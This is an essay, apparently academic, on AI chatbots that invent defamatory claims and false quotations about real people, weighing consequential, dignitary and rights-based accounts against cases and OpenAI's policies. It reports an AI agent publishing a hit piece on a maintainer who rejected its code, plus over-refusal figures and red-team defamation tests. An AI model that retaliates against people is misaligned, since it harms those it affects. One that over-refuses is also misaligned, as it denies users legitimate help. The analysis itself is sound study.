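When a reader doesn't believe a false story that an AI made up about someone, the story is ordinarily not a failed attempt to harm that person, because nobody intended the harm. If a rival had planted the story, he would have attempted harm, and the reader's good sense would be no credit to him. A hallucination is more like a tile that slides off a neglected roof and lands next to someone.

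On the consequential account, the accountant's complaint is about the chatbot's tendency to invent such stories, and this answer matters mainly as evidence of that tendency. English defamation law reaches a similar result. Tolen explains that a claimant must show serious harm, and that judges can strike out a claim when too little is at stake to justify the proceedings. He thinks Hood would probably have passed the test, because Hood's constituents had seen the answer about him.

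Under the dignitary account, the answer depends on whether we use Post's idea of honour or his idea of dignity. The accountant's honour is intact, since the only person who read the accusation thinks as well of the accountant as before. Dignity doesn't depend on belief in the same way, but a hallucination has no accuser, so the disrespect would have to lie in how the company responds to a complaint. A standard reply to one letter, like the one Holmen got, is weak evidence of contempt, because everybody gets standard replies. Battle's evidence would be stronger because, by his account, he used Microsoft's reporting form, exchanged emails with the Bing team and was still receiving generic acknowledgements while the false summary kept reappearing.

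Only the right to accurate data makes a false answer a wrong as soon as the chatbot produces it. It applies whether or not the reader believes the answer, and regardless of the company's attitude. If noyb is right that the rule also covers internal data, even an answer that nobody read would violate it.

That may seem too strict, but we already think something similar about records. If a police file falsely lists you as a burglar, you are entitled to have it corrected even before any officer reads it. You have this right because people rely on police files. Like the rule against napping in strangers' beds, it probably protects interests that a particular breach may not harm. The right covers a wrong birthday as much as an invented murder, so to explain why the murder is so much worse, we again need to appeal to the harm it could do or the contempt it could bring on Holmen.

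For the disbelieved accusation, it therefore seems best to treat correction and compensation separately. The accountant is justified in demanding that the company correct the falsehood as soon as the chatbot produces it. The same doesn't hold for compensation, because the accountant hasn't lost anything. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a very similar American case, a radio host sued over a false embezzlement story about him. The story's only reader soon confirmed that it was untrue, and the host lost the case.

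### Private people and public figures

Readers are more likely to doubt a fabricated accusation when it is about someone famous. Anyone who has followed Schaake's career will doubt that she is a terrorist, and can find dozens of articles about her work. Someone who looks up an unknown accountant may find nothing except the chatbot's answer, and will have reason to doubt it only if they know the accountant or are cautious about chatbots in general.

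Public figures can also respond publicly. Roose wrote about the hostile chatbots in the New York Times, and Hood's complaint made news around the world. Holmen could respond only by letting noyb publicly link his name to the murder story. For a private person, staying silent may be more sensible, even though it leaves the falsehood uncorrected.

More people ask chatbots about a public figure than about a private person, so a false answer given at the same rate will reach more readers. A politician may also be harmed more by each reader who believes it than a person whose employer and neighbours know the truth. American defamation law nevertheless gives public figures less protection, by requiring them to prove actual malice where a private person often needs to prove only negligence. One traditional reason is that public figures have better access to the press to rebut false claims. That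 reason also applies to false chatbot answers, but only if the person finds out about them.

Constituents told Hood what a chatbot had written about him, and readers sent Roose screenshots. Conversations with a chatbot are private unless someone shares them, and noyb says OpenAI doesn't properly answer people who ask what data it holds about them. The company may be able to count how often an answer has appeared, as Tolen points out, but the person described in it can't. Holmen learned of the murder story only because he happened to type in his own name.

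## Invented quotations

Invented quotations are usually easier to find than false answers in a private chat, because someone has published them. Scott Shambaugh, for example, discovered quotations invented for him when he read a news story about himself.

### Three cases from 2026

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code. He turned it down because matplotlib wants a human involved in every new contribution, and the agent then published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent's owner later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, but didn't explain why the agent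 kept running for six days after the attack.

Ars Technica covered the dispute without contacting Shambaugh. Its story attributed sentences to his blog that weren't there, including a warning that inaccurate AI-written claims about someone "can become part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh pointed out that the false quotation was now part of that record. His site blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that a chatbot had made up the words. The reporter, quoted by Slashdot, gave a different explanation. He said he had asked an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. When it wouldn't process the post, he turned to ChatGPT only to find out why, and ChatGPT's paraphrase ended up in his notes as Shambaugh's words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site took the story down the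 day it appeared and later apologised to Shambaugh.

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years, then ran the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis, and began writing a newsletter about journalism in October 2025. In March 2026, NRC reported that 15 of the newsletter's 53 issues contained false quotations, dozens in all. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never said the words. Vandermeersch wrote in his post *I am admitting my mistake* (2026) that he had used ChatGPT and other AI tools to summarise reports and had trusted the summaries. He had also warned colleagues about this mistake. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) adds that he learned late in 2025 that two issues contained false quotations and did not correct them.

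Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects our sense of reality, came out on 12 May 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026). A week later, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the parts its reporter checked. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He took responsibility for the errors and said he had not meant to fabricate anyone's views.

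### Why a quotation isn't a paraphrase

Suppose a reporter writes that a scientist expects a government plan to fail. A reader may suspect that the reporter misunderstood her. If the reporter instead prints "This plan will fail" as a quotation from her, the reader seems to be hearing from the scientist directly. Nobody is better placed to say what she thinks, so the reader has little reason to doubt the quotation.

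Quotations also show how a person talks. The journalist Kara Swisher told the New York Times that the solemn sentence about AI in Rosenbaum's book made her sound as if she had "a stick up my butt". Rosenbaum also quoted a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett as stating that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth". Barrett said that emotions are not reactions at all and that she tends to avoid the word "truth". The quotation may strike an ordinary reader as wise, but another psychologist might think she had abandoned her own theory.

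Rosenbaum quoted the philosopher Lee McIntyre as describing falsehood used "to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre said that the ideas fitted his work, and he thought it would be fine to describe it that way "without the quotation marks". He objected only to being quoted, because as far as he knew he had never used that phrase.

Removing the quotation marks would not have helped everyone Vandermeersch misquoted. He wrote that he should have presented the false quotations as paraphrases. *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review essay by one of the people he misquoted, replies that nobody could have paraphrased these words, because they didn't exist. Vandermeersch had quoted eight people as if their words came from the magazine's special issue on the future of journalism. None of the eight appeared in it, and NRC's reporter couldn't find the words anywhere else.

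In the essay, the misquoted writer describes spending "many minutes" searching for a time they might have said something foolish about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI summary pointed to somebody else's speech. People who often speak in public can't remember every remark they have made on a panel, so they may have to check their own record before they can deny a quotation. The writer also describes a constant, low-level anxiety that AI-written biographies will present a passing comment as the core of a person's beliefs. The lost time and the anxiety are small harms, but the writer is angriest that publishers attribute views to people who don't hold them and then blame a chatbot.

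### When altered words count as false

The leading American case on false quotations predates chatbots. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after criticising Freud's ideas. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for the New Yorker, recording more than 40 hours of tape. Her articles, published in 1983, made him look vain and foolish, largely through words she attributed to him. He sued for libel over six passages that differed from the tapes. Malcolm replied that some of their conversations had not been recorded.

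The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), described two ways in which a false quotation can injure someone's reputation. The quotation may attribute a false factual claim to the speaker, as when a newspaper invents an official's admission of a serious crime. It may also suggest a bad trait, either because the person said it at all or because of how they said it. If *Time* had made up its quotation of John Lennon saying that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus, it could have damaged his reputation whether or not they were more popular. The court added that people believe self-criticism more readily than criticism from others, because few of us admit to something shameful unless it is true. So if a chatbot invented an accountant's confession to fraud, it would probably do more damage than if it falsely said that a court had convicted the accountant.

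Masson was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood. He argued that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar was a known falsehood. The court disagreed, because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even a recorded speaker may ramble. It held that an altered quotation is false only if the change materially affects the meaning. The table compares three of Malcolm's passages with the tapes.

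| What Malcolm printed | What Masson said on tape | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
| He didn't know why he had put an insult to psychoanalysis in a lecture | He put it in because he believed it | Yes |
| He chose his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |

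The court allowed Masson to pursue his claims over five of the six passages. A jury eventually found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless, according to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, thought the majority's rule about meaning was too lenient. A writer who puts words in quotation marks asserts that the person spoke them, and if the writer knows otherwise, that is a knowing falsehood. Under the majority's rule, White complained, a reporter "may lie a little, but not too much". Writers who can't remember the exact words can leave out the quotation marks.

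White's argument is stronger for written sources than for interviews. A reporter who quotes a blog has the exact words on the screen and doesn't need to reconstruct a conversation or tidy up rambling speech. But if ChatGPT paraphrases a blog faithfully and a newspaper prints the paraphrase as a quotation, the majority's rule would probably protect the newspaper from a libel claim. Shambaugh would have little chance of winning one anyway, since the invented sentences did his reputation no obvious harm. He called them "nice quotes", though perhaps not entirely seriously.

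A false quotation can also change someone's meaning without making them look bad. In April 2026 the New York Times quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign that night. Tobitt reports that an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the speech quoted in the corrected article, Poilievre said only that voters should be able to petition to remove such politicians. The change is material, but few voters would despise an opposition leader for insulting defectors, so libel law offers him little.

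### A right to one's own words

German law is more useful to someone in Poilievre's position. In 1976 a regional branch of Germany's Christian Democrats gave its campaign speakers a model speech claiming that Erhard Eppler, a Social Democrat, wanted to test how much strain the economy could take. Eppler denied saying this and asked the courts to stop the claim. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980*, accepted that the alleged remark was not dishonourable, but held that the personality right also protects people against false attributions that impair their "self-defined social image". That image depends on how people see themselves rather than how judges or the public see them, so a court that decided whether the remark sounded like Eppler would be defining his public image for him.

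Eppler still lost, because he couldn't prove that he hadn't said it. The judges considered this burden fair, since the other side first had to specify when, how and to whom he had made the remark. AI-generated quotations can be easier to disprove. Ars Technica attributed its invented quotations of Shambaugh to a blog that anyone could read, and NRC's reporter could compare the quotations Vandermeersch used with the publications he named. An invented remark would be much harder to disprove if it were attributed to a private conversation.

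On the same day, the court decided a case about the novelist Heinrich Böll. After terrorists murdered a senior Berlin judge, a television commentator accused Böll of having helped prepare the ground for violence, and quoted him as calling the state a "dungheap". A lower court found this quotation false, but accepted two others because an average listener could reasonably have understood Böll that way. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980) overturned the ruling. It held that a false quotation is an especially sharp weapon because it makes the person testify against himself, and that critics may interpret ambiguous words as they like but must make clear that they are interpreting.

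The American judges in Masson's case also refused to protect a "rational interpretation" printed as a quotation, so the two courts agree on more than their theories suggest. They differ mainly in what the injured person has to show. In the United States, the false words must damage the speaker's reputation, while in Germany it can be enough that they take away the speaker's say over how to present themselves. The German right rests on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development, but the reasoning about self-presentation is closer to the rights-based account than to the dignitary one.

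### Interviews that never happened

In an earlier German case, a weekly magazine ran a front-page interview in April 1961 about the private life of Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. A freelance journalist had made up the entire interview, and the publisher hadn't checked it. In July the magazine printed her short statement that the interview had never taken place. She sued anyway, and the courts awarded her 15,000 marks. The publisher objected that the civil code allowed money for non-financial injuries only in a few listed cases, which didn't include violations of the personality right. The Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973) upheld the award. The civil courts had limited such awards to serious violations by defendants who were sufficiently to blame.

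The judges in Eppler's case classed false interviews about someone's private life as violations of the private sphere. This makes sense if privacy includes deciding whether to discuss your marriage with the public at all. The invented interview made Soraya appear to have discussed hers, even though readers learned nothing true about it, just as viewers of a sexual deepfake learn nothing true about a woman's body.

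In April 2023 another German magazine, *Die Aktuelle*, did much the same with AI. It put a smiling Michael Schumacher, the former Formula One champion, on its cover and advertised his "first interview". Schumacher has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013 left him with a serious brain injury, and his family keeps his condition private. The magazine added on the cover that the interview "sounded deceptively real", but disclosed only in the article inside that AI had generated his answers (Cyprus Mail, 2024). In one answer, he appeared to say that he could stand and even slowly walk a few steps, according to GPFans.

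The publisher, Funke, apologised, dismissed the editor and agreed to pay the family €200,000. The settlement became public through the editor's case against Funke. Press Gazette reports that a Munich labour court found her dismissal unfair and that Funke appealed. Because the family settled, we can't infer from the sum how a court would have valued the wrong.

The invented answers also left the family with no good way to correct them. If relatives had said whether he could walk, they would have disclosed what they had kept private for almost ten years, but if they had said nothing, some readers might have believed the magazine. This resembles the forced denials that Rini and Cohen describe, except that the people under pressure to speak were his relatives.

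### The flattering quotation

McIntyre's case is close to that of a flattering quotation that the supposed speaker agrees with and gains from. She would lose a libel suit in the United States because nothing has damaged her reputation. White would agree, despite his stricter view of quotation marks. He imagined Malcolm falsely quoting Masson as saying that he wore contact lenses, and thought a judge should dismiss a claim over the quotation because it could not be libellous. A false light claim by McIntyre would probably fail too, since the sentence attributed to her is hardly offensive.

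Under German law, the answer depends on how we read the judgment in Eppler's case. On a narrow reading, the false words must impair the image the speaker defines for herself, and words she agrees with arguably don't. But the court also based the right on a person's freedom to decide whether and how to share their statements. A politician may privately favour a tax rise but not want to announce it before an election. On this broader reading, the newspaper has wronged the speaker by speaking for her, even though it guessed her opinion correctly. She would still be unlikely to receive money, because a single complimentary sentence is hardly a serious violation.

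On the consequential account, one easily overlooked harm arises when someone asks the speaker whether she said it. She would be lying if she said yes, but saying no may sound as though she is backing away from the view. McIntyre had to explain to the New York Times that he accepted the ideas but not the words. Such a conversation takes only a few minutes, though, which is a small loss compared with what our speaker has gained from the publicity.

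Invented quotations also harm speakers in general. The Supreme Court warned that public figures would become more wary of talking to journalists if journalists could print their own interpretations as quotations. That risk is a good reason for a rule against invented quotations, including flattering ones, but it doesn't make this speaker worse off.

On the dignitary account, the wrong depends largely on why the newspaper wanted her name. Quotations lend authority to whoever prints them. A writer who knowingly attributes his own sentence to a respected scientist uses her for that authority, and another scientist of the same standing would have done just as well. He objectifies her in two of the ways Nussbaum describes, by treating her as a tool and as interchangeable with others. This is true even if the quotation flatters her, because the writer needs her to sound impressive.

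Vandermeersch's case shows how such a complaint can develop from an honest mistake. While he believed his summaries, he was careless with other people's names but not contemptuous of them. Once he knew that two issues contained false quotations and left them online, he was knowingly using those people's names to support things they hadn't said. The same would apply to our newspaper if its editor discovered the error but left it uncorrected, assuming that nobody would object to a compliment.

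On the rights-based account, the speaker is wronged even before the editor finds out, because it was up to her whether to say the sentence. Kirkpatrick similarly thinks people should be the only source of acts that others present as theirs. This right is also easier to limit than a right over one's face. Everyone may still describe her views, criticise them, mock them and get them wrong, as long as they don't present their words as hers. As the German judges pointed out in Böll's case, quoting people correctly is not a serious burden, and a writer who is unsure of the wording can paraphrase.

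The right can't require perfect accuracy, because readers expect journalists to remove an "um" or correct a verb. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with every misleading quotation, since someone can copy a sentence exactly and still distort it by leaving out the next one. To cover such cases, we would have to extend the right from a person's words to a fair presentation of their views, as German law does, which would make its limits less clear. The narrow right is enough for the flattering quotation, though. It explains why she can ask the newspaper for a correction, and why McIntyre could accept a sentence as a description of his work but not as a quotation.

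### With permission or a label

People often attribute words they made up to someone else without wronging that person. Usually the person has agreed to it, or readers can tell that the words aren't really theirs.

Ghostwriting depends on the named author's agreement. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who had used AI to write it. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," he said, according to Tobitt. He had rejected some of the AI's suggestions and chosen to publish the result, so no one had spoken for him without permission. The flattering quotation would not have wronged the speaker either if the newspaper had first read it to her over the phone and she had said, "Yes, quote me on that." If she approves it only after publication, she may forgive the newspaper or adopt the sentence as her own, but the newspaper still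 printed it without asking.

A speaker's consent doesn't settle what the publisher owes its readers. The Financial Times added a note to an article by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to shorten it, which the newspaper's rules forbid. Readers may have had a complaint even though Hausmann had none. The reporter Kaitlin Durbin did object when, during her honeymoon, the news site Cleveland.com put her name on a story she had neither written nor reviewed. "Does cleveland.com think they just own my name now?" she asked. The site has since removed her byline and called it an error.

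Satirists normally work without their subjects' consent, since few politicians would approve jokes about themselves. They rely on readers recognising that the quotations are invented. The Supreme Court mentions a California case in which a television reviewer made up a conversation between a station executive and a producer. The man who sued over the words attributed to him lost, because no reasonable reader would have thought he had said them. A satirical quotation can lose this protection when somebody copies it without the context that shows it is a joke.

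A novelist can write a quarrel between Sigmund and Anna Freud because readers know that novels contain invented speech. The same lines in a biography would need a warning that the author had imagined them. Neither Freud can consent, so the warning is their only protection. It keeps the author from passing off the lines as the Freuds' own words, though an unfair portrayal could still upset their descendants.

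A labelled simulation openly shows what an AI system produces when it imitates someone. Ars Technica permits AI-generated material if the site labels it clearly and uses it for demonstration. Suppose a newspaper asks a chatbot to answer questions about the budget in the style of the finance minister, and prints a notice above every answer. The minister has little to complain about if the notice is hard to miss. *Die Aktuelle* put its explanation inside the magazine, where people who saw only the cover at a newsstand would not read it.

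Even if the cover had said "invented by AI" in large letters, the magazine would still have used Schumacher's name and face without permission to make entertainment out of an illness that his family keeps private. The journalist Julia Angwin's class action against Grammarly, which sells writing software, raises a similar issue. According to the essay in the Columbia Journalism Review, she objects that the company used her name and those of dozens of other journalists to suggest that they were contributing their editing skills to its product. A notice that the journalists weren't involved would correct that impression, but Grammarly would still be using their names to sell its software.

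## What a model should do when a request concerns a real person

A chatbot has to respond within seconds, usually with only its training, the user's request and perhaps a web search to go on. It can't phone a speaker to check a quotation, as a journalist can, and the person it describes isn't there to object. Each of the three accounts suggests a rule for what it should do.

### How sure a model should be

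On the consequential account, a model should answer a question about someone if the expected benefit of answering is greater than the expected harm. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, b the benefit of a true answer and h the harm of a false one, and count silence as zero. Answering is then worthwhile if

p × b > (1 − p) × h

which is the same as

p > h ÷ (b + h)

Suppose someone asks which university a senator attended. A wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, so we can set both b and h to 1. The threshold is 1 ÷ 2, and the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose instead that an employer asks whether an accountant has a fraud conviction, and a false "yes" would do 99 times as much harm as a true one would do good. With b = 1 and h = 99, the threshold is 99 ÷ 100, so the model should answer "yes" only if it is more than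 99% likely to be true.

This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, applied in reverse. It starts with the damage a mistake would do and uses that to set the required confidence level.

The threshold also depends on the benefit of a true warning. If the person asking is about to hand the accountant their life savings, that benefit might be ten times as large, which lowers the threshold to 99 ÷ 109, or about 91%. The high threshold applies only to accusations. "I found no record of a conviction" won't lose the accountant a job, and it is true even if the search missed something.

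When a model accuses a little-known person from memory, the accusation will rarely have close to a 99% chance of being true. Suppose one accountant in 1,000 has a fraud conviction, and the model reports every real conviction but also invents one for every fiftieth innocent accountant. For 1,000 accountants, it will report about 21 convictions, only one of them real, so each accusation has less than a 5% chance of being true. To reach 99%, the model would have to invent a conviction less than once in about 99,000 answers about innocent accountants.

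The model also needs an accurate estimate of p. Suppose it answers only when its estimate is at least 99%, but those answers are right 95% of the time. On the question about the senator's university, this overconfidence hardly matters, because the average answer still gains 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points. On the question about fraud, the average "yes" loses 4 points, since 0.95 − (0.05 × 99) = −4. A model should therefore base any accusation on a source the reader can open, such as a court report, rather than on its own confidence. It should also check that the source is about the right person, unlike the one Bing linked to for Jeffery Battle.

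Hedging may help less than one would hope, because suspicion alone can keep someone from getting a job. A reader commenting on Palacios-González's 2023 essay *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem* pointed out that someone choosing among 200 applicants has little reason to take a risk on the one a chatbot links to sexual harassment, even knowing that chatbots make things up.

### Contempt and consent

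The dignitary account implies that a model should refuse to sexualise or degrade a real person, even if the user promises to keep the result private. The consequential account supports the same refusal because a model can't check such a promise.

The rights-based account suggests three rules. A system should confirm that a person has agreed before it makes a realistic image or recording of them. It should never present invented words as a real quotation. And the company that runs it should give people a way to object to how it represents them.

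Consent is the hardest of these, because the person who would have to give it isn't in the conversation. A user can easily claim that she agreed, even if she didn't. Asking about consent might make some users reconsider, but it wouldn't stop the maker of the hidden image.

The rule on quotations is much easier to follow because no one has to judge intentions or estimate harm. When a chatbot works from a document, a simple program can search the document for every phrase the chatbot puts in quotation marks and remove the marks if the words aren't there. This check would have caught the false quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh.

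### What OpenAI tells its models and users

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. Users can override a "user" rule by explicitly telling the model to, and hints in the context can override a "guideline".

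The Spec's advice on uncertainty resembles the confidence threshold. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But the ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another, so a model can't use it to decide whether to answer at 60% confidence or only at 99%.

The Spec asks for more caution when a mistake would be serious, but it defines seriousness by "the potential consequences to the user". An employer who wrongly turns down the accountant may lose almost nothing, because someone else can do the job. If h counts only the employer's loss, it might be 1, which gives a threshold of 50%, but it might be 99 if it also counts the accountant's loss. Deciding whose losses to count can therefore matter more than any improvement in the model's calibration.

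The Spec's introduction lists damaging errors about a person among the risks OpenAI wants to reduce, which covers cases like the accountant's. But its advice on expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, while its rule against giving out private information is a root rule. So on paper, the accountant has firmer protection against a chatbot that reveals a real phone number than against one that guesses that the accountant has a criminal conviction.

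The Spec also has a rule against gratuitous abuse. If a user complains that a co-worker types slowly, the model should sympathise without making fun of the co-worker, but it should supply a roast when a short, balding professor asks for one. Both verdicts seem right, and the dignitary account can explain the difference, because the professor has chosen to be the butt of the joke. But this is a "user" rule, so the user can lift it with an explicit instruction unless another principle forbids the result. The user could therefore permit a joke about the co-worker, even though that permission should come from the co-worker.

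In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI promised "a hard line" on sexual deepfakes even as it explored allowing erotica for adults. Its rules for users are more specific. The *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban defamation, impersonation, "non-consensual intimate content" and the use of someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity".

The ban on using a likeness seems to apply only when the person hasn't consented and the result could confuse people. It would then allow a clearly labelled fake that confuses nobody, even without consent. This suits cartoonists, but Kirkpatrick thinks that admitting to a forgery doesn't excuse it. For intimate content, the rule depends on consent alone. This fits Kugler and Pace's survey, in which labels made non-sexual deepfakes more acceptable but not sexual ones. The consent rule also covers an image that is kept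 hidden. xAI's instructions to Grok, as Jane Doe's lawsuit describes them, took the opposite approach.

### Opting in and opting out

A company can establish consent more reliably by asking the person to be depicted than by asking the user. OpenAI's video app Sora did this for its own users in 2025. According to Michigan Public (2025), people who joined the app recorded themselves speaking and filmed themselves from several angles, then decided whether others could put them in videos. The app's name for this feature was "cameo".

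The same app let people make videos of many celebrities and historical figures, including Princess Diana and Malcolm X, without explicit consent. MPR News (2025) reports that OpenAI announced new policies in response to concerns from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies. Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures "only after an outcry from family estates and an actors’ union". A private person, such as an accountant, usually has no such group to object for them, so a system that waits for complaints will tend to protect the people who are best organised.

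For still images, OpenAI relied partly on public figures opting out. Its July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, told users not to edit a picture of any real person without "explicit consent". But ChatGPT could often generate a public figure from a text description, and public figures who disliked this could opt out by filling in a form. A few months earlier, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) had remarked that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know that they could.

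Failing to opt out is poor evidence of consent, because people may stay silent whether or not they consent. But requiring politicians to opt in would be worse, because few of them would agree to be satirized. Even an opt-out would let a minister who dislikes being mocked block cartoons. A more sensible rule would let public figures object to realistic images but not to obvious caricatures. Nobody should have to ask a company not to make sexual images of them.

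Private people who want to opt out of having AI images made of them would first have to give the company a photograph, because software has to recognise a face to block images of it. Some people would reasonably prefer a system that refuses to undress anyone.

### How models behave in tests

A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

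*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the few tests that directly concern false claims about private people. Apertus 1.5 is a family of open language models led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Before release, evaluators tried to get the models to defame private individuals in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. In one test, they used a two-stage prompt that treated an invented lawsuit as fact. In another, they looked for biographies accurate enough to identify a real person but wrong about that person's life, much like ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

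The results varied with the language and the name, but the models refused to write the great majority of the biographies. The rest carried disclaimers or were too vague to connect with a real person. The models also rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian, which the evaluators had included because it has relatively little training text. The evaluators judged the models better than other commonly used open models and did not block the release.

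The report gives no percentages for these tests, so we can't tell how often the Serbian answers went wrong. The weakness may still matter a great deal to particular people. If most of the accountant's clients speak Serbian, the model's good behavior in English does little to protect the accountant. On the consequential account, the expected harm depends on who reads the answer, and here the readers would be the people whose opinion matters most to the accountant. The dignitary account raises a question of equal standing, since the developers knew that one group had less protection and released the models anyway. However, they also published the problem, which suggests they did not act out of contempt.

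Some of the good behaviour may also come from a general tendency to refuse. Xu and colleagues tested the models on requests designed to detect needless refusals. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% in its finished version. For the larger model, the figure rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the requests deserve a refusal, so the researchers consider only the trend meaningful. A model that refused every question about people would pass any defamation test, but nobody could use it to check whether a politician has a conviction.

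When a question contains a false premise, the model should correct it rather than refuse to answer. If a user asks how long the accountant spent in prison, "I can't discuss that" may sound like confirmation, so a better reply is "I have no record that this person went to prison." In August 2026 OpenAI updated the Model Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

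A good set of rules is only useful if a system can apply it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 1,000 conversations, each with three written policies of increasing difficulty, and asked which rules the conversation had broken. At the first level, the systems could judge each rule separately. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote everything in invented terminology. The best system, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

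These figures look worse than they are, because each policy contains about twenty rules and a single mistake counts as failure. A system that judged each of twenty rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all twenty right in about 54% of cases. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. The drop at the second level is more worrying for rules about real people, because they need many exceptions. In one test conversation, a user asks for help with a named person's public social media posts. An editor's deadline triggers one exception to the policy, and a question about location data triggers a requirement for written consent. A rule that allows satire but not deception, and nudity only with consent, has a similar structure.

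Users can also look for gaps in the wording, as some of Grok's users did by asking for one small change at a time. A filter that looks for forbidden words will miss this, so the system has to compare the final picture with the original photograph to check how the edits have changed the person in it.

### What refusing costs

In April 2023 Palacios-González asked ChatGPT which British philosophers had faced accusations of sexual harassment. It listed some who had and some who, as far as he could tell, had not. It supported the false entries with invented dismissals, a non-existent public letter and dead links. A colleague who asked a similar question got a list on which every name was wrong. Several of the people named had published on sexual ethics, and the model had apparently linked them to misconduct because they wrote about it.

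He proposed that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from answering such questions. One objection is that this would also hide real cases. He replied that anyone interested in those could search the internet for authoritative sources.

The first reader to comment on the essay objected that it is hard to see where the ban would end, since people also want to know about murder, embezzlement and scientific misconduct. The reader added that people have good reasons to ask, since they may be choosing a business or romantic partner, and that a ban would most hurt those with less time, skill or money, who are the least able to find out some other way.

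This objection has become stronger since 2023. Palacios-González could send people to a search engine, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and many people ask a chatbot first. But chatbots can now search too, so a better option than a ban is to let the model name people only when it finds a reliable report about each one. The threshold should apply to every name separately, because a list of ten names that are each 95% likely to be right has only about a 60% chance of containing no false accusation.

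Blocking individual names is cruder still. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor it had falsely described as a criminal. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged another blocked name, David Mayer, by mistake. Blocking a name prevents false accusations, but it was a poor response to Hood's complaint about being misdescribed, because it also prevents the chatbot from saying that he was the whistleblower or summarising a letter that mentions him. The block also affects everyone else who has the same name.

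Withholding information about a real person does the most harm when that person is powerful. The 2025 Model Spec says that a model should be able to give information about public figures if it is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". Read literally, this would allow a model to withhold a minister's bribery conviction, since disclosing it could harm the minister. OpenAI presumably had home addresses in mind, but the wording shows how easily a rule designed to protect private people can protect someone whose conduct voters need to know about.

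With satire, both helping and refusing can do harm. The Spec tells the model to help a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, because "It’s not lying if the user doesn’t have a reasonable expectation of truth". The user knows the statistics are invented, but the article's readers may not. That risk is small with unemployment figures. If the article invents a quote from a real finance minister, the model could reasonably make the joke broad enough that people would still recognize it in a screenshot.

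### Six requests

The table applies the rules to six requests, assuming that the model knows nothing about the user beyond the request itself.

| Request | Consequential | Dignitary | Rights-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this private person have a criminal record? | Report one only if a reliable source and a good reason justify it | Don't expose old faults for no purpose | Report nothing inaccurate |
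| Does this politician have a conviction? | Answer from a reliable source | Answer | Answer accurately; no consent needed |
| Write a satirical speech for the prime minister | Write it | Write it, without degrading anyone | Write it if readers will know it is invented |
| Make a nude from this photograph | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse without the person's own consent |
| Write an endorsement of my product by a named dentist | Refuse, because it would mislead buyers | Refuse, because it uses her as a tool | Refuse unless she approves the words |
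| Write dialogue for a dead figure | Write it | Write it unless it demeans them | Write it if marked as invented |

The accounts agree about the politician's conviction and largely about the nude, so a developer can get the most urgent cases right without deciding which account is right. They agree less about the details of the other requests.

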